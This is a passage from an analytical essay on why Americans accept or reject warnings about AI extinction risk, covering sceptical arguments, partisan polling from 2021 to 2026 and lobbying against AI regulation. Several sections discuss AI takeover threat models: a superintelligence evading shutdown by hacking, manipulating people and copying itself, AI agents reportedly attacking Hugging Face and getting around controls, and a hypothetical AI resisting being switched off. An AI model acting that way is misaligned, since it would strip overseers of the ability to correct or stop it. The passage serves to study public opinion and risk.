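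Dietterich wanted researchers to assess each risk and benefit carefully instead of asking how much people should worry. Someone who thinks extinction is likely could want the same, so his criticism isn't evidence that he thinks the danger is small.

### A catalogue of sceptical arguments

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts more than thirty objections into six groups: priorities, technical matters, safety research, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who believes that people cannot control superintelligent AI indefinitely, and he answers nearly every objection as he lists it. The technical group is the largest, with 13 objections, including the claim that superintelligence is impossible. Yet at most one in seven of the Americans who disagreed with the statement mentioned control, capability or AI's lack of a body. About half gave a reason that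 belongs in the priorities group, which has only five objections. This must be partly because the statement was about priorities.

The list is useful, but its labels are not neutral. Yampolskiy compares some sceptics to people who deny climate change. He files the claim that most AI researchers aren't worried under "biased objections", although it is a factual claim that could be true. He also thinks it would be difficult for a "sharp mind" to study the best literature and remain unconvinced, but the sceptics in the 2023 forecasting debate did so.

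### "Other things matter more"

A thoughtful version of this objection grants that AI may be dangerous and asks what additional effort would achieve. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1% and a research programme would remove one hundredth of it. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 800,000 lives on average. If the programme removed only one part in 100,000 of the risk, it would save 800. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, whereas the results of a vaccination campaign can be measured.

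Yampolskiy replies that a safe superintelligence could solve the other problems too, but that assumes such a system is coming and that people can make it safe. It is more persuasive to point out that the statement puts AI "alongside" other dangers and doesn't ask anyone to neglect them. (Whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms is a separate question.)

One respondent in 2023 wrote that AI risk, unlike other threats, was not "actively happening". The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes that claim harder to defend. But it does little to weaken the more thoughtful version of the objection, which is that the same money might do more good if spent on malaria than on AI.

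### "Not yet"

Many respondents seemed to think that if today's AI can't cause extinction, nobody needs to worry about it now. As Rethink Priorities notes, this follows only if they also assume, for instance, that AI won't become capable of it soon and that people could respond in time. Experts often leave out assumptions too. In *Why They Disagree*, the automated analysis of podcast interviews, 76% of the speakers' conclusions about AI rested on at least one unstated premise.

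A better argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows what dangerous systems will look like, so much of the early safety work may turn out to be useless. Past false alarms are also some reason for doubt. One respondent recalled writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity.

Waiting is safe only if dangerous systems are further away than the time needed to prepare for them. If preparation takes 15 years, people can wait 15 years before starting if the systems are 30 years away, but they are already late if the systems are 10 years away. Since nobody knows when dangerous systems will arrive, even a modest chance that they will arrive sooner is a reason to start early.

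Recent events have weakened this objection more than the others. A respondent in 2023 said that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take dictation. Two years later, AI systems reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, which skilled forecasters had thought very unlikely by then. This is a reason to expect powerful systems earlier, but how much earlier is unclear. Someone who thought the danger was a century away could halve that estimate and still feel no urgency.

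### "It won't kill everyone"

Most people who said AI would not cause extinction gave little argument. Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, gave one in a remark that Yampolskiy quotes. He argued that doomsday scenarios depend on a long chain of events, and that the disaster is averted if any link fails. If there are five links and each has a 50% chance of holding when the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 3% chance of holding.

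The result depends heavily on the probability assigned to each link. At 80% per link, the overall chance rises to 33%. There may also be many chains of events that lead to disaster. Yampolskiy argues that a sceptic who finds a flaw in one has not ruled out the others, including the possibility that somebody builds a harmful AI on purpose. Even if AI does not kill everyone, humans could still permanently lose control.

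The events of 2025 and 2026 bear mostly on the early steps in the argument for AI risk. Someone who has only ever doubted the last step, that an AI could defeat all attempts to stop it, has little reason to reconsider.

### "People will stay in control"

Several respondents wrote that AI does only what people program it to do, or asked why nobody could just switch it off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* develops this into a stronger "checkpoints" argument. Before a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, let it gain access to weapons and fail to shut it down, and they could intervene at each step. Until the economy is fully automated, the AI would also need people to supply its electricity and computer chips, so it would have a reason to keep them alive.

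In reply, the philosophers' analysis argues that a superintelligence could get past the later checkpoints by hacking, manipulating people and copying itself. This argument relies heavily on defining superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds people at virtually everything. It doesn't settle whether weaker systems would misbehave first and give people time to react. The philosophers consider the decision whether to build a superintelligence the most promising checkpoint, but they doubt that developers would recognise the danger or agree to stop. They note that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for in 2023. One of the philosophers works for that institute.

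The Hugging Face attack refutes the simple version of the objection, but the evidence is mixed for the checkpoints version. People discovered the attack and no lasting loss of control followed, as we would expect if that version were right. However, OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs, which weakens the argument because it depends on people intervening when they have the chance.

Other critics say the real danger is human failings, such as careless developers and malicious governments, and that fixing these would make studying AI takeovers unnecessary. The public seems to share this emphasis. According to The Decoder, a survey by Anthropic found that Americans worry far more about people misusing AI than about AI going rogue. The philosophers agree that correcting human failings would remove many risks. But they add that working out which failings matter most may require studying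 the extreme scenarios, and that the claim is uninformative if every disaster counts as a human failing.

### "Machines don't want anything"

People who thought AI couldn't cause harm often said that it has no consciousness or emotions. Yampolskiy answers that the danger doesn't depend on what a system feels. Two people said that AI has no body, and he would reply that a program with internet access can hire people and spend digital money.

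The computer scientist Yann LeCun makes a more serious argument. He says that people seek power and survival because evolution gave them those drives, and that engineers have no reason to build them into machines. The usual reply, known as instrumental convergence, is that almost any goal would give a machine a reason to stay switched on. LeCun anticipates this in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, saying that engineers would have to be both extremely talented and "extremely stupid" to build such a capable machine without obvious safeguards. He and his critics therefore disagree partly about whether safeguards would work.

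The attack on Hugging Face supports the reply to LeCun, because the agents that carried it out had no bodies and nobody had given them a desire to attack companies. But one break-in for the sake of a test doesn't show that the agents had a general drive for power or survival.

### Have the reasons changed since 2023?

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Rethink Priorities' question and coded the answers, so we don't know whether the percentages have changed. In a spring poll, YouGov (2026) found that 45% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race and 38% were not, but it did not ask why. YouGov has also sorted open-ended interviews about AI into 13 themes, including long-term existential risk, but those interviews covered general attitudes to AI rather than reasons for rejecting a particular warning.

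Many people still give AI a low priority, as Jain's 2026 poll of voters showed. Many also believe in AI's benefits, but that belief need not lead them to dismiss the risks. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that majorities considered the benefits good reasons to develop advanced AI and the risks good reasons not to.

Beliefs about AI's capability are harder to measure. Android Central reports that in October 2025, 61% of Americans told YouGov it was likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence". About five months later, 54% told YouGov that AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so. Opinion may have shifted, but many people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them. Dietterich's complaint about leading questions therefore also applies to reassuring ones.

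### Reasons that come after the conclusion

Rethink Priorities warns that its respondents may not have known their real reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but when the experimenters asked why, none mentioned its position.

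Someone who finds extinction absurd at first sight, and is then asked why, may likewise write down the first respectable reason that comes to mind. People who agree with the warning may do the same. Rethink Priorities did not code the answers of those who agreed, but many simply repeated that AI was a risk. A reason found afterwards can still be a good one, so this possibility doesn't show who is right.

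Researchers could test whether a reason matters by removing what people object to. For example, they might show a random half of a sample the statement without its comparison to pandemics and nuclear war. If far fewer people disagreed in that half than in the other, the comparison was a cause of disagreement. Researchers could also answer each person's objection and ask again. Someone who accepts the answer but keeps the same conclusion and gives a new objection may be rationalising, or may have had two good reasons from the start. To tell these apart, researchers should ask people for all their reasons before answering any.

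The Hugging Face attack offers another test of whether people's stated reasons shape their opinions. If they do, people who said in 2023 that AI does only what it is programmed to do should have grown more concerned since then than people who said that climate change matters more. If both groups changed equally, their stated reasons probably had little to do with their opinions. Rethink Priorities' sample is too small for this test, with about 30 people who mentioned control and 123 who mentioned other priorities. Even if all of them answered again, the difference in the share who had grown more concerned would have to be about 29 percentage points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

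## Parties, trusted figures and peers

Rethink Priorities' respondents gave their own reasons for dismissing the extinction statement, but people are also influenced by what their party's leaders say, whom they would be agreeing with, and how friends and colleagues react. Most research on these influences concerns welfare, immigration and climate change. For AI, several years of American polls show a divide opening between the parties in 2025 and 2026, but not what caused it.

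### Following one's own party

Copying a party can be a sensible shortcut. A voter who has usually agreed with a party, and has no time to read about AI, may come closer to their considered view by adopting the party's position than by guessing. But voters also choose parties they already agree with, so a match between leaders' and supporters' views doesn't show who followed whom.

Donald Trump had at various times taken both the liberal and the conservative side of many questions. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope could therefore truthfully tell some Americans that he supported a policy, such as a higher minimum wage, and tell others that he opposed it. A control group answered the same questions with no mention of him. Republicans moved towards whichever position they heard was Trump's, even when it was the liberal one. Those who knew little about politics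 were among the most likely to follow him.

Some of them may have been showing loyalty to Trump in a survey without changing their minds. Evidence from real politics makes this less likely to be the full explanation. Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard were surveying the same Danes repeatedly when two parties abruptly reversed their positions on welfare benefits (*How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, 2021). Supporters of those parties soon changed their opinions too, including people who had held the opposite view.

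### Recoiling from the other party

People can turn against a policy because the other side supports it. In experiments for *Polarizing Cues* (2012), Stephen Nicholson told Americans which politicians supported a bill. Support from a leader of their own party did little to win people over, but support from a leader of the other party turned them against it. The weak effect of own-party support doesn't match Barber and Pope's findings, so the strength of each effect probably depends on the leader and the issue.

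It makes some sense to oppose a bill because a party whose goals you dislike supports it, since the bill may well serve those goals. It makes much less sense to reject a factual warning for the same reason. If a senator would have given the warning whether or not AI was dangerous, the warning is uninformative and gives you no reason to think AI is safe.

For the same reason, a warning is more persuasive when it comes from an unexpected person. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs (2018) found that corrections of false claims about climate change worked best when they came from Republicans, who seemed to have nothing to gain by making them. A few such unexpected people warn about AI. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a forum in Washington in September 2026 headlined by the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.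 Company executives are in a weaker position, since 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies in the Quinnipiac University Poll from the same month.

### Protecting a group identity

The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that people reason in ways that protect their place in a group. One person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but it can lose them friends. They therefore benefit from believing what their group believes, and people who are good at reasoning will be better at finding arguments for it. Kahan and colleagues (2012) found that Americans with the most scientific knowledge and numerical skill were the most divided over how dangerous climate change is. Extinction from AI is similar in that hardly anyone can affect it by being right about it.

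The main challenge to this account is that people with no group to protect could produce the same results. Suppose two people read a report that an AI system resisted being switched off. Before reading it, one thought this 80% likely and the other 10%. Both believe that such a report would appear with probability 0.9 if the system had resisted and 0.2 if it hadn't. By Bayes' rule, the first should now be 95% confident that it resisted and the second 33%. The second reader concludes that the report is probably wrong, which looks like bias to an experimenter, but both readers have treated the evidence in the same way. James Druckman and Mary McGrath (2019) made this argument about climate change. The opinions of people who trust different sources will move apart even if they are all trying to get the answer right, and the opinions of those who read the most will move furthest.

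Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested the issue more directly in *Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging Is Undiminished by Countervailing Party Leader Cues* (2023). They gave 4,531 Democrats and Republicans arguments on 24 policy issues, and told some of them that their party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's position changed people's opinions, often by more than the argument did. But the argument moved people about as far whether or not they knew their leader disagreed with it. If people were defending their identity, they should have resisted the argument more once they knew it went against their side.

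For AI, this suggests that a Republican who knows what Trump thinks may start out less worried but still respond to a good argument. However, the leaders in the experiment only took a position on a policy and did not call their opponents liars. Such an accusation could also discredit the argument.

An experiment on group identity and AI was under way in the autumn of 2026. The registered plan, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), is to have some Americans think about their economic group and others about their cultural group, then compare their opinions on AI policy and how they divide $100 between charities. With 600 to 800 participants, the study can reliably detect only fairly large differences (about half a standard deviation) between the effects of the two kinds of identity, so a null result would not rule out smaller ones.

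### Staying silent

People can also publicly reject a warning that they accept in private. The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called one version of this the "spiral of silence". People who think they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes their view look rarer than it is and leads still more people to keep quiet. Jörg Matthes and colleagues (2018) reviewed the research and found that people speak up a little less when they think others disagree with them. The average correlation was about 0.1, though it was stronger in conversations with family, friends and neighbours.

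A weak tendency to keep quiet can still mislead listeners. Suppose 60 of the 100 people in an office worry about AI and 40 don't. If a quarter of the worried people say so, and half of the others say they aren't worried, a new colleague will hear from 15 people who worry and 20 who don't, and will conclude that most of the office isn't worried.

Americans underestimate how many others support climate policies. Gregg Sparkman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 6,119 people and found that 66% to 80% supported major climate policies, depending on the policy. The same people guessed on average that only 37% to 43% of Americans did. Polls on AI usually ask people what they think, not what they believe others think, so it is unclear whether Americans misjudge each other about AI too. The organisers of the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI evidently suspected that experts misjudged each other,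 since one of their aims was to show how many shared the concern.

### How climate change became a party issue

In the late 1990s, about half of Democrats and about half of Republicans told Gallup pollsters that the effects of global warming had already begun. The scientific evidence grew stronger over the next decade, but by 2008 only about four in ten Republicans said this, compared with about three quarters of Democrats.

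An early sign of the split between the parties over global warming came in the autumn of 1997, when President Bill Clinton's administration campaigned for an international treaty to limit emissions. For *The Impact of the Fall 1997 Debate about Global Warming on American Public Opinion* (2000), Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser surveyed Americans before and after the campaign. Average opinion barely changed, so the campaign would have seemed to have no effect if the results hadn't been broken down by party. But strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved apart, mainly because Democrats became more convinced.

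In *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (2013), Deborah Guber used years of Gallup polls to look for the cause of the later split. Global warming divided the parties' supporters more than other environmental problems, such as polluted rivers, did, which suggests that Republicans weren't just less interested in nature. The division was widest among people who said they understood global warming well, so it probably didn't arise simply because Republicans hadn't heard about the problem. Guber concluded that people had learned their positions from party leaders. The pattern also fits Kahan's theory and the idea that people rely on different sources, so it is better evidence that party matters than of how it matters.

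In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula conclude that Republicans became sceptical about climate change largely in reaction to Democrats who championed the cause. Many other scholars blame Republican politicians and groups, some of them funded by oil companies, that set out to cast doubt on the science. Merkley and Stecula counted who appeared in American news coverage of climate change and found that Democratic politicians were much more prominent than Republican ones or organised sceptics. Scepticism among Republicans tended to rise after periods with more messages from Democrats. They also ran an experiment with 3,000 people to compare cues from the two parties.

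The experiment is evidence that such a reaction is possible. The historical part is less certain, because Democrats made the news when they proposed climate laws, and those proposals also gave conservatives on talk radio a reason to attack the science. A count of news stories would include the Democrats but miss some of the attacks. Republicans may also have disliked the proposed laws themselves, which would be solution aversion.

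Guber's conclusion and theirs have different implications for people who campaign about AI. If voters mainly follow their own leaders, campaigners need to persuade Republican politicians. If Republicans mainly react against Democrats, a campaign could lose their support just by becoming popular with Democratic politicians, even if no Republican leader spoke against it.

### Is AI going the same way?

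The longest series of polls on AI by party comes from Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026). It shows the share of each party's supporters who are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life:

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | −14 |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | −14 |
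| 2023 | 59% | 46% | −13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | −9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | +1 |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | +7 |

Democrats and Republicans were equally concerned about AI in 2025, which made news as a rare case of agreement, but in hindsight concern was rising among Democrats and falling among Republicans. The gap between the parties has moved 20 points in three years. Concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while it hardly changed among moderates in either party. Over two years, the share of Democrats who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose from 58% to 75%, while the share of Republicans stayed at about 70%.

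Other surveys from late 2025 also found little difference between the parties. Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 Americans for the University of Wisconsin in October 2025 (*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society. Clearer Thinking, using data from the same month, found that people's politics had no significant effect on how worried they were about AI overall. Eom and colleagues called AI a relatively nonpartisan issue when they published their results in June 2026, but their data were eight months old by then and the parties had probably moved apart.

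Nearly all of the change in worry about extinction has been among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who worry about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If conservatives were reacting against Democrats as Merkley and Stecula describe, their worry should have fallen as liberals' worry rose. It barely changed, so this part of the divide looks more like the autumn of 1997, when strong Democrats changed their views and strong Republicans mostly did not.

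In Pew's figures, Democrats' concern stayed at 46% from 2023 to 2024, then rose by five points in each of the next two years. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and promoted AI enthusiastically, so Democrats may have turned against AI because they associated it with him. But Republicans' concern had already begun to fall by 2024, when Biden was still president, so Trump's presidency cannot be the whole explanation. Age may also play a part, since Democrats tend to be younger and young people have particular reason to worry about entry-level jobs.

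The two surveys that the Annenberg Public Policy Center carried out in 2026 show how each party's answers changed over about four months:

| Answer | Democrats, Feb–Mar | Republicans, Feb–Mar | Gap | Democrats, Jun–Jul | Republicans, Jun–Jul | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the United States will be negative | 45% | 38% | 7 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
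| Opposes new data centres in their area | 57% | 39% | 18 | 69% | 54% | 15 |

None of the gaps between the parties widened. Opposition to data centres rose in both parties, slightly more among Republicans. People who live near a planned data centre may pay more attention to their electricity bills than to their party's position.

These results don't contradict Pew's. Pew's gap moved by six points between 2025 and 2026, or about two points every four months. Annenberg's gap would have to change by about seven points between its two surveys to stand out from chance, according to a rough calculation from its sample sizes that allows for most people having answered both.

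### Views of risk, companies and regulation

People can hold several opinions about AI that a single survey question would miss. In early March 2026, Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reported that 52% of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. The share was higher among Republicans (58%) and supporters of Trump's MAGA movement (61%). In April, Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* found that 53% of Republicans had a favourable opinion of AI, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one. If both surveys describe the same voters, at least 11% of Republicans like AI but are also extremely or very concerned that it will take control. They may enjoy using it, or think that America needs it to compete with China.

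Opinions of companies have changed separately. In the Harris Poll described in Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems*, Republicans rated OpenAI's reputation 1 point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Over that period, OpenAI became a partner in a large data-centre project that Trump announced at the White House. A Democrat could have rated the company lower for this without changing their mind about whether its products are dangerous. The gap for Anthropic was only 1 point, although the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. This suggests that people don't rate companies purely by how they get on with Trump, since Anthropic would then have been much more popular with Democrats than with Republicans.

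Views on regulation depend partly on who would do the regulating. Mahoning Matters' *Divided Americans agree on one issue — AI — for the first time* gives Pew's figures from March 2025, when 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Most Democrats trusted the European Union to do so, while most Republicans did not. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had also become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI. Democrats are therefore more likely than Republicans both to want stricter rules and to doubt that this government would write good ones.

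Mentioning a politician makes the divide far larger than it is on any of the questions about AI itself. In its first survey of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump. Among Democrats, 73% said better, while 68% of Republicans said worse. But 22% in each party expected no difference between the two politicians on AI, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration, so many voters evidently hadn't yet come to associate AI with one party.

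Democrats and Republicans still share several aims on AI. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an Associated Press report on an AP-NORC poll, says that about eight in ten Americans, including most Democrats and most Republicans, considered it very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The parties differed more over competing with China and protecting the environment. In late September, Scripps News' *40% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted rules for AI in political advertising.

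### Before and after the hoax posts

On 14 September 2026, Trump called fears that AI would destroy the world a hoax and compared them to warnings about climate change, as RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026) reported. He also accused Democrats of spreading the fears, according to Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*. His supporters thus received cues about both their own side's position and who was on the other side. The next day, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, offered a milder version, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. Johnson said Trump only meant that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years", which a person could accept and still want safety rules.

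Pollsters surveyed Americans both before and after the posts appeared. Earlier in the year, YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that some technology would end the human race, and in July it asked about the speed of AI's development. A Politico poll, reported in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), ran from 13 to 15 September, as the posts appeared, and grouped people by their 2024 vote. The AP-NORC results came out after the posts. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from 18 to 21 September, and ABC News published its figures in October.

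| When | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| July | AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| After the posts | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| 18–21 September | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
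| October | High risk that AI causes human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |

The gaps are larger after Trump's posts than before them, but the posts may not be the cause, because almost every row uses a different question and wording alone can reverse the result. The Fox News poll in March found Republicans more worried than the average voter about AI taking control, while YouGov found them less worried than Democrats about technology ending humanity.

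The two questions about speed are the closest match. YouGov's total in July (63% too quickly) and AP-NORC's later total (64% too fast) are almost identical, yet the gap between the parties roughly doubled. The trend in Pew's data would account for only about one point of that increase over two months. If the rest of the increase is real, Democrats and Republicans moved by similar amounts in opposite directions, so Democrats' reaction to Trump may have mattered as much as Republicans' loyalty to him. But two polling organisations can easily differ by several points within each party, because they recruit respondents differently and offer different answer choices.

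Even two identical polls couldn't isolate the effect of the posts, because in the same week the head of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down, the leaders of OpenAI and SpaceXAI echoed him, and current and former Anthropic employees were warning the public. Democrats and Republicans may have heard about these events from different news outlets. Identical polls that were large enough could still show that the parties had moved apart by more than would be expected by chance. With 800 supporters of each party in each poll, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 9 points in the gap.

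A stronger test would be to ask people who had answered before 14 September the same questions again, and also whether they had heard what Trump said. If the posts changed minds, worry about extinction should have fallen more among Republicans who had heard of them than among Republicans who hadn't, but worry about something Trump didn't dismiss, such as AI in political advertisements, should not have. This test would be weaker than an experiment, because Republicans who follow the news also differ in other ways from those who don't. But an experiment would now underestimate the effect, because many people in its control group would already know what Trump thinks.

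The posts did not start the divide. Pew's latest survey ran from 22 to 28 June (SSRS, 2026), almost three months before the posts, and Democrats were already the more concerned party. Trump can at most have widened a gap that was already growing. The gap is still small compared with the one on climate change, where the parties were about 35 points apart on a basic fact by 2008.

### Pressure among researchers and company staff

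Peers may influence people who work on AI more than political parties do. People in the field depend on one another for jobs, references and often friendship, and an engineer who thinks the company's product could kill everyone is in an awkward position with colleagues.

There is some evidence of pressure to keep such worries quiet. In 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms. Soon afterwards, 13 current and former employees of AI companies wrote in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that staff feared retaliation for speaking out. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all those who still worked at OpenAI. This pressure comes from employers, though colleagues who own shares have the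 same interest in keeping criticism quiet.

The researcher Jacob Coxon made a similar claim when he left Anthropic in September 2026. According to the summary in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, people who build AI systems say in private that the technology could be capable of killing all humans by the end of the decade. If this view is common among them, the public is hearing a more relaxed view than the experts hold. But this is one former employee's account of private conversations, and he may have talked mostly to people who shared his fears.

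Pressure can also work in the other direction. Some companies and research institutes were founded by people who worry about AI, and employees there may find it harder to admit that they think the danger is exaggerated. A sceptic who fears losing a grant is in much the same position as a worried engineer who fears losing shares. After writing *Democratising Risk* (2021), a critique of how scholars study existential risk, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp said that colleagues had urged them not to publish it, for fear of offending the donors who fund much of the field. Their paper concerned the field's methods more than the danger from AI, and they too were describing their own experience.

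An anonymous survey can avoid this problem by asking researchers both what they think and what they expect their colleagues to think. Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 specialists in language technology this way for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). About one in six agreed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in their field, but respondents had expected nearly half to agree, probably because the most enthusiastic researchers were also the most vocal. In the same survey, 36% thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Few researchers were saying anything like this publicly at the time, months before the release of ChatGPT and the public warnings of 2023.

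## Campaigns against AI-risk messages from 2023 to 2026

Investors, companies and some AI researchers had been arguing against AI-risk messages for more than three years by the time Trump called fears about AI a hoax. They used essays and lobbying campaigns, and later election spending. Some rebutted the warnings, while others attacked the motives of the people giving them, changed the subject, or told audiences in advance to expect misleading claims.

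### Andreessen's essay

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023, a week after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. He answered five fears in turn: that AI would kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, worsen inequality and help bad people do bad things.

Andreessen answered the extinction warning by arguing that AI is software that people build and control, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He called the idea that it would decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". The usual reply is that a system doesn't have to be alive or hostile to do great damage while pursuing a badly chosen goal. Andreessen also objected that people who predict extinction offer no testable hypothesis. That is a fair complaint about the last step of their argument, but researchers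 can test earlier steps, such as whether AI systems get around the controls people place on them, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did.

Andreessen then turned to motives, borrowing the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers". During Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol out of conviction, and bootleggers made money from it. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely fear AI, while the bootleggers are executives who want rules that keep out competitors. This is source discrediting, and it is hard to answer because Andreessen grants that many worried people are honest. But his argument is about who would gain from regulation, not about how large the danger is. Andreessen's own firm invests in AI companies, so readers have as much reason to ask about his motives.

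The essay is structured much like one of McGuire's refutations, but nobody has tested whether it makes people resist a fuller case for AI risk. Many of its readers had probably just seen the extinction statement in the news, so for them the essay was an ordinary rebuttal that came too late to inoculate them.

### What opponents said about SB 1047

In 2024, the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed a bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers of the most expensive AI models test them for catastrophic risks and keep the ability to shut them down. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* calls it the first American proposal to require safety tests of powerful models before their release. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against it, the start-up investor Y Combinator circulated a letter, and several companies and researchers joined in. Their main claims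 varied a good deal in accuracy:

| Claim about the bill | What the bill provided | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse | An early version made developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which punishes deliberate lies; lawmakers later took this out | False |
| Start-ups would have to comply | It covered models that cost over $100 million to train, and modified versions that cost over $10 million | False for nearly all start-ups |
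| Developers of open models would need an off switch for copies they no longer control | The early text was unclear; the final text covered only copies under the developer's control | Fair at first, then false |
| It would regulate the technology instead of its harmful uses | It did set duties for developers of models | True, though people disagree about whether this is a fault |
| It would "let China take the lead on AI" | – | A forecast that nobody can check |

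Opponents who made the claim about start-ups could have made a better argument, though a much less alarming one than the threat of prison. Many small companies build on models that large companies release for free, and they would have suffered if the bill had made the large companies stop releasing them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost when smaller ones might be equally dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He did not repeat the claim about prison. The false claims may still have helped to recruit the opponents he heard from, but the veto can't show whether they did.

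### The argument about China

Andreessen's essay ended by claiming that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance", as quoted in Transformer. The article traces this argument to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement addressed to Trump that read "America Must Win the AI War". A Meta-funded group, the American Edge Project, ran television and Facebook advertisements on the same theme. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the administration's AI plan. In those comments, it also cited China as a reason to relax copyright rules.

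The argument that regulation would let China overtake the United States in AI does not address whether AI could cause extinction. It can still be a good argument against regulation if the rules would noticeably slow American companies, Chinese companies would overtake them as a result, China would not adopt similar rules, and a Chinese lead would be worse than the harm the rules prevent.

The fourth condition depends on what people fear. If a set of rules would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2 percentage points but raise the chance that China takes the lead by 10 points, the rules are worth having unless a Chinese lead would be more than one fifth as bad as the catastrophe. Someone who expects the rules to lower the risk by only 0.02 points would reject them if a Chinese lead were more than one five-hundredth as bad. Two people who agree completely about China can therefore disagree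 about the rules because they disagree about how dangerous AI is, which is the question the argument was meant to replace. If the danger is that nobody can control the system, it also matters less which country builds it, except that one country's developers might be more careful than the other's.

Transformer also disputes the facts. China's main AI plan never mentions human-level AI and focuses on spreading existing applications through industry. Its government has not pooled the country's computing power into one project. The Chinese company Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The article discloses that its funding comes mainly from a foundation that also funds work on AI risk. Its evidence is strongest against the idea of a race to build superhuman AI. It is weaker against a more modest version of the argument, because a country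 could gain an advantage by quickly spreading AI through its factories and armed forces, without trying to build anything superhuman.

People who warn about AI also cite competition with China. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that the United States should stop China from buying advanced chips so that democracies get powerful AI first. People who have heard this from someone worried about AI may find it natural when an opponent of regulation says America must hurry.

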